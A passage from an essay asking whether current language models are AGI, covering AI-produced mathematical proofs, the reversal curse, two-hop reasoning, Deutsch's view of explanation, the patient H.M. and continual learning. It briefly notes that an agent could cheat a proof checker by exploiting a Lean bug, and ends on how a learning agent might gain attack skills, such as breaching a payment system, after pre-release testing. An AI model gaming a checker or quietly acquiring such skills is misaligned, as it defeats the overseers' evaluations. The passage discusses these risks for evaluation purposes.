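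The agents followed three mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's proof rather than inventing their own argument. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, occasionally told them what to do next, with instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng and colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me kept a map of the theorems and what each depended on.

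Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human project with the same goal, compiled the proof himself and looked for signs of cheating, because an agent could in principle exploit a bug in Lean to "prove" anything. He found only about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, and they were harmless. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said the work adds nothing to mathematics.

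For B3, it doesn't matter that the theorem was old. A system that could not follow valid steps could not have written this proof, so this version of the complaint is false of current agents that work with a checker. The model was internal, but Anthropic describes it as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which customers can use. We can't tell from the proof how often the agents got a step wrong at the first attempt, because Lean rejected the bad steps and the agents tried again. The shop's servers catch fewer mistakes than Lean does, since they will carry out many mistaken commands without reporting an error.

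### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a person's name followed by a description. When given the description and asked for the name, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 showed the same weakness with real people. It correctly answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of the reversed questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

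The shop's model might have this trouble after training on "the order service logs in as kestrel". The training step raises the probability of "kestrel" after "the order service logs in as", but the penalty doesn't depend on how likely the model is to write "order service" when asked who uses kestrel. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network. One block of the network's weights stores facts in the forward direction, and another would have to store them in reverse. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores the same as the wrong ones.

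Developers can reduce the problem by also training on reversed sentences, or by hiding words at random and training the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied the second method on four benchmarks. It worked only when the training made the model predict the first item, here the order service, as well as the second. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate facts rather than as one fact it could use either way.

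Failing to reverse a statement isn't always a failure of logic. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, if every service that restarted has the new password, other services that didn't restart may have it too. A fair test has to use a valid inverse, such as going from "the order service's account is kestrel" to "kestrel is the account of the order service".

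The models in Berglund's experiments could reverse a fact when it was in the context window, so the reversal curse is a problem of recall rather than deduction. People have milder versions of it. Most of us, for example, find it much harder to recite the alphabet backwards. In the shop, an agent that reads the account name in a configuration file can use it in either direction. The curse matters when nothing in the context reminds the model of the fact it needs.

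### Combining two facts without writing anything down

To say which team owns the order service's account, the model has to recall that the service uses kestrel and then recall who owns kestrel. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and kestrel is the bridge. If the model writes "The order service uses kestrel" before it answers, only an ordinary one-step question remains. Answering is harder when the model has to do it at once.

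Failure at a two-hop question is informative only if the model knows both facts. Ofir Press and colleagues therefore measured what they called the compositionality gap:

gap = two-hop questions answered wrongly ÷ two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts

If the model recalls both facts needed for each of 100 questions but answers only 60 of the questions correctly, the gap is 40%. Larger GPT-3 models recalled more facts, but the gap did not shrink.

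One reason is that a network passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and a lookup in a lower layer can't use something that a higher layer finds later. The model therefore has to find "kestrel" early enough for higher layers to look up its owner. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models found the bridge, but the higher layers often didn't use it.

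*Physics of Language Models* (2026) shows how hard it is to train this ability. Models had to give a person's year of birth. Every model scored at least 99.1% when this took one step. But when they first had to identify another person, without writing the name, only the largest models of the standard design, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%. With 500 tokens of background text in the prompt, they lost most of their advantage over guessing.

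Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used an artificial set of facts to test whether models learn a general method for combining two of them. A standard network answered almost none of the questions whose linking entity had never appeared in a training example that combined two facts. Zhang and Chen then built networks that go through their layers twice and pass the linking entity to the second round as if it were a word. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. But language models train on every word, and when trained this way, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the network could still recall both facts.

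However, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models recalled a bridge and used it before writing anything. So models can combine facts silently, but small ones do so unreliably. Both new experiments used models far smaller than Astra, and only the largest did at all well in the birth-year test, so we can't assume that Astra fails as often.

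B3 also doesn't follow from models failing when they don't write out their steps. An engineer can deduce even if she needs a notepad. Silent steps would still be useful, because a model that can take two steps for each one it writes can reason twice as far in the same amount of text. They may also help it connect related facts. A model that never connects the order service with the finance team won't write down the step that links them.

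### Finding something new

Mathematical results from 2026 are the best test of the claim that models can only recombine what people have written. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) says the model was general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August, and on 6 October the company released 372 results at once.

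A proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed later that month. When a circular ripple travels inward across a pond, the water jumps as the ripple reaches the centre, but only for an instant. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that waves in general behave this way, focusing much less at a typical moment than at the moment of strongest focus. Sogge's conjecture has consequences for the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. A wave can consist of many narrow beams that, like the needles, point in different directions. If the beams could overlap very tightly for a long time, the wave would stay focused, so a limit on focusing also limits how tightly needles can overlap.

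Mathematicians proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model later proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The key was a new auxiliary equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

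| | Local smoothing | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Found the proof, including the auxiliary equation | Rewrote a known proof in Lean and supplied the missing steps |
| Lean | Verified the finished proof | Verified every step and rejected failed attempts along the way |
| People | Posed the conjecture and proved special cases | Found the proof, simplified it, built the platform and set some priorities |

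The same announcement included a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is, roughly, that no method can solve a certain basic kind of logic puzzle much faster than by trying an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Most experts believed it, and hundreds of papers had used it as an assumption. A model that could only repeat its training text would have repeated that belief.

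The originality of the methods is harder to judge. Scientific American's article on the Erdős result, *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI didn't think the model had invented anything fundamentally new. Henry Yuen reached a similar view of a proof that starts where his 2016 paper stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the proof gets further with techniques that specialists in other fields probably already knew. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over credit. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of tackling the problem after learning about a method he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one, and that OpenAI denied this.

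The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, looks less familiar. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI's help.

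Most human mathematics also extends earlier papers with borrowed techniques, so Yuen's example doesn't show that the model lacks something mathematicians have. If "recombining" includes what the model did with local smoothing, then recombining can produce new knowledge, and saying that the model only recombines is a much weaker objection.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 results came from about 4,000 open problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the models were not just searching for cases that break a rule. The average result used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing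 AI progress in mathematics*.

Only ten of the 372 came with their prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much direction people gave for the rest. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), which covers that proof and other results from the same month, says people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

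### David Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch would say that the second colleague is asking for the wrong ability. In the 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch argues that a general intelligence is defined by its capacity to create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticize their guesses, and that neither repeated observation nor deduction supplies the guess. Before 2000, every one of the thousands of calendars Deutsch had seen showed a year beginning with 19. He wasn't surprised when that pattern ended, because his explanation of how calendars work implied that it would.

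Deduction can't create explanations, because it only draws out what the premises already contain. Lean's proof checker applies the rules of logic more reliably than any person, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Deutsch's argument would therefore replace B3 and B4 with the premises that current models can't create explanations and that a general intelligence must be able to.

He also holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. "The order service still has the old password" is a good explanation in this sense because it accounts for the time of the first error and predicts that the new password will work when someone tries it by hand. "The cloud is having problems" is a bad explanation because it would fit any outage.

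The 2026 proofs counter part of this argument. The axioms of mathematics have endless valid consequences, almost all of them useless, so a prover has to guess which ones are worth pursuing. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof was such a guess. Anthropic also reports that, when working on new problems, Claude seems to use partly finished Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, which is very close to Popper's cycle of guessing and criticizing.

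But a proof shows that a statement is true, while Deutsch wants an explanation of why the world is as it is. In mathematics, people had already chosen the questions, and Lean could check the answers. A scientist often has to notice that there is a problem, and no program can verify the explanation. Mathematics is also well suited to training with automatically checked rewards, so success there may not carry over to fields where answers can't be checked automatically. OpenAI itself calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

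In September 2025, Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether he would be convinced by a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch said he would. VentureBeat's list of results from November includes a candidate framework for quantum gravity. That framework isn't yet a successful theory, and if people chose the problem and the first strategy, the model can't tell the story Altman described. So the question is still open by the test Deutsch accepted, although the claim that models can't make creative guesses of any kind now looks wrong.

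### Why debugging is mostly not deduction

The shop's engineer uses some strict deduction, such as concluding that the database is running because it refused the password. But the main inference in the repair is what philosophers call abduction, or inference to the best explanation. If the service had the old password, its logins would fail, and its logins are failing, so it probably has the old password. This is invalid as a deduction because other causes could produce the same failure.

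This example uses invented numbers to compare three causes of rejected logins, given that the errors began a minute after the password change.

| Cause | Chance before looking at the time | Chance of errors starting in that minute | Product | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service has the old password | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 98.5% |
| A new release overwrote the password setting | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.7% |
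| Someone locked the account | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.9% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.457. A careful agent would act on a probability of 98.5% but be ready to revise it. If it finds that the shop released new code at 2 a.m., the second cause becomes much more likely. New information can never weaken a valid deduction in this way, because the conclusion is true whenever the premises are.

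The calculation also assumes that the real cause is in the table. When none of the agents in the cloud-repair tests suspected the failing disk, better deduction would not have helped them. The agents that let an unrelated glitch distract them from the true cause had a guess but failed to criticize it. Deutsch's account of thinking describes both mistakes better than B3 does.

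## Must a general intelligence keep what it learns?

Even if nothing a released model does ever changes its weights, the second colleague still needs premise B2, that a general intelligence must keep what it learns, to conclude that the model is not AGI. One could defend B2 by making memory part of the definition of AGI, or by arguing that much of an employee's value comes from experience, so a system that forgets can't do most jobs. The best-known counterexample is a man who lost the ability to form lasting memories but still scored normally on intelligence tests.

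### Ten areas, ten points each

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, with a well-educated adult as its yardstick, makes memory storage one of ten areas worth ten points each. In October 2025 they published scores for two models:

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
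| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, which is part of on-the-spot reasoning, so by this test B3 was false more than a year ago.

To test storage, an evaluator gives the system some information and later checks whether it remembers. The evaluator might ask it to recall an address from earlier in the day, summarize the ending of a draft it read yesterday, or format a balance sheet to the standard the team discussed this week. Neither model earned any of the ten points, four of which are for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall.

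Because the total is a simple sum, a model with no storage loses exactly ten points. Full marks for storage would have raised GPT-5's total only to 67. It lost another 25 points on speed, working memory, retrieval and vision, so it had substantial weaknesses besides forgetting.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the areas equally to prioritize breadth, but this can produce strange results. Remembering the gist of stories, films and events is worth three points, the same as having a natural-sounding voice. Yet the shop could manage well with an engineer who never speaks, and could hardly manage with one who remembers nothing from last week.

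Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would make every area essential:

total = (score 1 × score 2 × … × score 10)^(1/10)

Each score here is a percentage of the ten points available, and a zero in any area makes the total zero. GPT-5 would get 0 with no points for storage, 49 with one point and 61 with all ten. The first point would matter four times as much as the other nine together, which is no easier to defend. The ten separate scores are more useful than either total because the shop can use them to see which weaknesses would affect its work.

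Even under this definition, a model with fixed weights could still score above zero for storage. The tests measure what a system can recall or do later, and a harness that saved the address could put it back in the context window. The shop's note about restarting the order service would similarly help with a test of remembered procedures. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure underlying abilities rather than success through "compensatory strategies", and keeping notes could be such a strategy. The argument from definition therefore also depends on whether notes count as memory.

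Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, rejects humans as the standard for judging AI. He compares the AI industry to aircraft makers, who are no longer trying to build a bird. He argues that language models already reason, though not as humans do, and that systems built around them will also learn continually in their own way. If he is right, a test modelled on human memory could miss a system that learns by other means. That would be a reason to test whether the system improves at its work, however it stores what it has learned.

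### A man who could not form new memories

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., had fewer seizures afterwards but could form almost no new lasting memories of facts and events. The psychologist Brenda Milner worked with him for decades, and he never learned who she was. Yet his IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 about two years after it.

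If H.M. still had general intelligence, then a general intelligence doesn't need to keep what it learns, and B2 is false. He resembled a language model in several ways. He kept most of what he knew from before the operation, could hold a conversation, and could remember a number for as long as he kept repeating it. When something distracted him, he lost the number, much as a language model loses a repair log when the harness clears the context window.

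H.M. had 27 years of experience before he lost the ability to form memories. His case therefore shows that a mind can remain intelligent after losing this ability, but not that it could have become intelligent without ever having it. A released model also depends on earlier learning, which took place in training, so the comparison with H.M. is closer than it first appears.

A more serious difference is that H.M. could still learn skills. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember having tried it before. He also learned the layout of a house he moved into after the operation. Practice was still changing his brain, so he is not an example of an intelligence with fixed weights.

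In another respect, the model is better off than a person with amnesia. The person has to remember to look in their notebook, or be reminded to, while a harness can put the right note in the model's context every time.

The IQ test consists of short problems that don't require remembering the previous day, so it didn't measure the ability H.M. had lost. His working life shows how much that ability mattered. After six months of attaching cigarette lighters to cardboard display frames at a rehabilitation centre, he could not describe the work or the place. He depended on other people's care for the rest of his life.

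H.M.'s case is good evidence that someone can reason normally without storing new facts. This defeats B2 if "general intelligence" means the ability to reason about a wide range of problems. But if AGI means a system that can do most paid work, his case supports B2, because he could not do an ordinary job despite an above-average IQ.

### What an employee learns on the job

Dwarkesh Patel based his argument on his own experience with language models in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy up transcripts, choose clips from interviews and help write essays. He rated their work 5 out of 10 and saw no way to help them improve as his human editors had. "The reason humans are so useful is not mainly their raw intelligence," he wrote, but their ability to build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements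 as they practise.

Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying to play Charlie Parker. Patel thought no student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, and that users of language models were likewise limited to improving their instructions.

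He did see models learn within a session. After he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, a model could make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Automatic summaries didn't solve the problem. Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, the models of mid-2025 would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment. But in the same essay, he said the simplest explanation of Claude Code's ability to build a working application from a vague request was that "baby general intelligence" powered it. His argument therefore supports B2 only if AGI has to be able to do people's jobs.

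The saxophone example and Javed's example of people relearning to walk both make learning from notes seem less effective than it is for the shop, because most of what an engineer needs to know about the order service would fit on a page. Software engineering is mostly text, and Patel himself expected summaries to work less well in other fields.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back in most useful work. In software engineering, he said, they couldn't match people who had three hours for a task, usually because they got confused or managed the work badly. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought some fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would probably be enough, but no company offered this as an easy feature. He thought people learn at work largely by noticing that something went well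 or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models, he said, were worse at judging their own success and needed more examples, but he saw both as differences of degree.

Greenblatt's point about learning from fewer examples also suggests that B2 may demand too much. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If a machine could learn as much per operation as the best human learners, it would therefore quickly become vastly superhuman. Patel reached a similar conclusion by arguing that copies of a model could learn different jobs and pool what they had learned. So if B2 means that an AGI must learn as well as a person does, the first system to qualify may already be on its way to superintelligence. A weaker version of B2, which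 requires only that an AGI keep enough of what it learns to do its job, avoids this problem.

Lambert gave a different reply in his newsletter, Interconnects, calling continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that nobody had yet given a model all the relevant records of their job in a form it could easily use. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, everything he had published there came to only about 500,000 tokens, which some models could already process at once. He expected models to handle such records much better in 2026, and expected something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

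The evidence so far partly supports him, including the modest gains from better notes at Epoch's board game. A smaller example comes from Patel's podcast. In an advertisement that accompanied a September episode, Patel says his team uses a sponsor's product, Grok Bot, to match his notes to moments in an interview, suggest edits based on a file of his preferences and propose clips. Choosing clips was one of the jobs he had complained about in 2025. Because this is paid promotion, it is weak evidence of how good the suggestions are, but it does show that a file of preferences can now do some of what he wanted.

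### Karpathy, Sutskever and Patel's change of mind

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint to Patel in October 2025. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said of current models. Willison points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern. Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to fix everything that kept models from filling that role. That estimate covered not only memory but also too little intelligence, weakness at handling images and sound, and trouble operating a computer.

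Another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, emphasized a different weakness a month later. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. He was also planning for the model at his new company, Safe Superintelligence, to learn from its use in the world.

Generalizing and remembering are separate abilities. A system with perfect memory but poor generalization could record a thousand repairs and still be unable to work out the next one. A system that generalized well but kept no lasting memories would be more like H.M., able to reason about a new fault but needing to start again the next day. Better notes would help the second system much more than the first. If Sutskever is right that current models generalize poorly, lasting memory alone won't make them good employees.

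Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he had changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mostly because of the speed of progress in mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do best, since researchers can measure whether a change improves a model without needing much new theory.

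His opinion of the models changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that they lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that is worse than people at almost everything: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." That label is odd, given that he saw baby general intelligence in the much weaker Claude Code of 2025, but he is now comparing models with people across the whole range of jobs, and his complaint about video editing is the same as before.

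These views are compatible if AI research is one of the narrow things that models can do well. A model that forgets everything between sessions might still help invent one that doesn't. A commenter who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, made this argument under Patel's original essay in June 2025. At the time, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. The commenter gave even odds for the end of 2028, because automated research would bring such inventions forward. Patel has now accepted much of that reasoning. On this view, even if B2 is true and current models fall short of AGI, AGI may not be far away.

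The inventions may still not come. In September, Patel (2026) asked his guests in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what technical reason would best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might keep excelling at whatever people turn into a benchmark without generalizing well, while continual learning remained unsolved. He thought this unlikely. John Schulman, of Thinking Machines, said that people repeatedly greet a new model as AGI, then find after a month or so that it "starts to feel dumb". We would usually hope that a new employee would seem more capable after that time. But Schulman attributed the disappointment to weak judgement and poor self-checking, so better memory might not prevent it.

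### Which system are the colleagues judging?

The two colleagues are judging different systems. The first cites a repair that the model and its harness made together, while the second criticizes only the weights. To compare their arguments fairly, we have to choose one system and ask what it can do and what learning it keeps.

Suppose the administrator changes the database password again three months later, as the shop's rules require, and orders start failing.

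| System | What it has from the first repair | What happens the second time | Does it keep what it learns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, in a bare harness | Nothing | The repair takes another ten minutes | No |
| The model with its notes and tools | A note about the password and the restart | The repair takes about two minutes | Yes, if the notes cover it |
| The laboratory and its successive models | Perhaps some practice on similar faults | A newer model may be quicker, but doesn't know this shop | Yes, but slowly and in general terms |

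If we consider only the weights, the second colleague is right about forgetting, and whether the model is AGI depends entirely on B2. Someone who takes "general intelligence" to mean only the ability to reason can treat the model as they would treat H.M., while someone who takes it to mean the ability to hold a job has good reason to say that the model fails. But the shop would never use the weights alone, because it would let the model keep notes, just as it lets its engineers keep them.

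The shop uses the model together with its notes, and a useful note meets B2 for this particular fault. A good engineer would learn more from the fault, though. After the second outage, if not the first, she would notice that the failures follow the three-month schedule and prevent a third by changing the service to pick up new passwords by itself. That would be more impressive than using a note to make the repair faster, and a capable model might do it from two notes and a calendar. If it did, the second colleague would have to explain what was still missing, and could fairly point to judgement and habits that nobody can write down.

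In the third row, the learner is the laboratory, which learns from one model release to the next. If it trains a new model on records of outages, that model may be better at handling password failures everywhere. But, as with Cursor's updates, the new model probably won't have learned the shop's odd arrangement with its invoicing program, and the shop may not have let the laboratory use its records at all. The old model has learned nothing, just as an engineer learns nothing when the shop replaces them with a better-educated one.

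Another problem with counting the laboratory as an artificial intelligence is that it employs people, who choose the data, build the practice tasks and decide what to fix. It was therefore generally intelligent before it trained any models. This objection weakens as models take over the work. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If that share approached 100%, the whole process of finding a weakness and training it away would be artificial. The laboratory could then be AGI even if no model it released kept anything it learned.

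The time between updates also matters. A lesson that turns up at a random point in a three-month cycle waits six weeks on average before the next round of training even begins. The commenter from *AI 2027* imagined companies fine-tuning their models every week and then every day, with more and more data from real jobs. With daily updates, the average wait would be twelve hours, about as long as an engineer might take to sleep on a problem. It would hardly matter whether we said the model had learned or the laboratory had taught it. But the shop would still need the update to include its own lesson, which might require a separate version of the model.

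So fixed weights rule out AGI only if we judge the weights apart from the notes and also require an AGI to keep what it learns. The second colleague would have a stronger objection if it were that the whole system, including its notes, improves less over six months than a person would. That objection would still apply if the weights changed every night, and the shop could test it by recording how much each improves.

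### A system that learns is harder to test

Learning on the job would make a model more useful, but Epoch AI points out that it would also make it harder to tell before release whether the model will have dangerous abilities, because it could acquire them afterwards.

Suppose evaluators find in January that the shop's agent can't break into a protected payment system. The agent then spends six months reading logs, fixing logins and learning which accounts give access to which machines. By July it may be able to break in, although nobody intended to teach it how. If copies at thousands of companies pool what they learn, as Patel imagined, the ability could also spread to companies where no agent had learned it.

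The risk doesn't depend on changing the weights, because an agent could save a method of attack in its notes. But notes are easier to supervise, because the shop can delete a dangerous one and check what the agent can do without it.

Evaluators could also let a system practise before they test it, as Epoch does with its board game, and measure how fast it picks up a dangerous skill. But a few weeks of practice before release can't reproduce a year of work in the shop, so they would have to keep testing the agent after it started the job.
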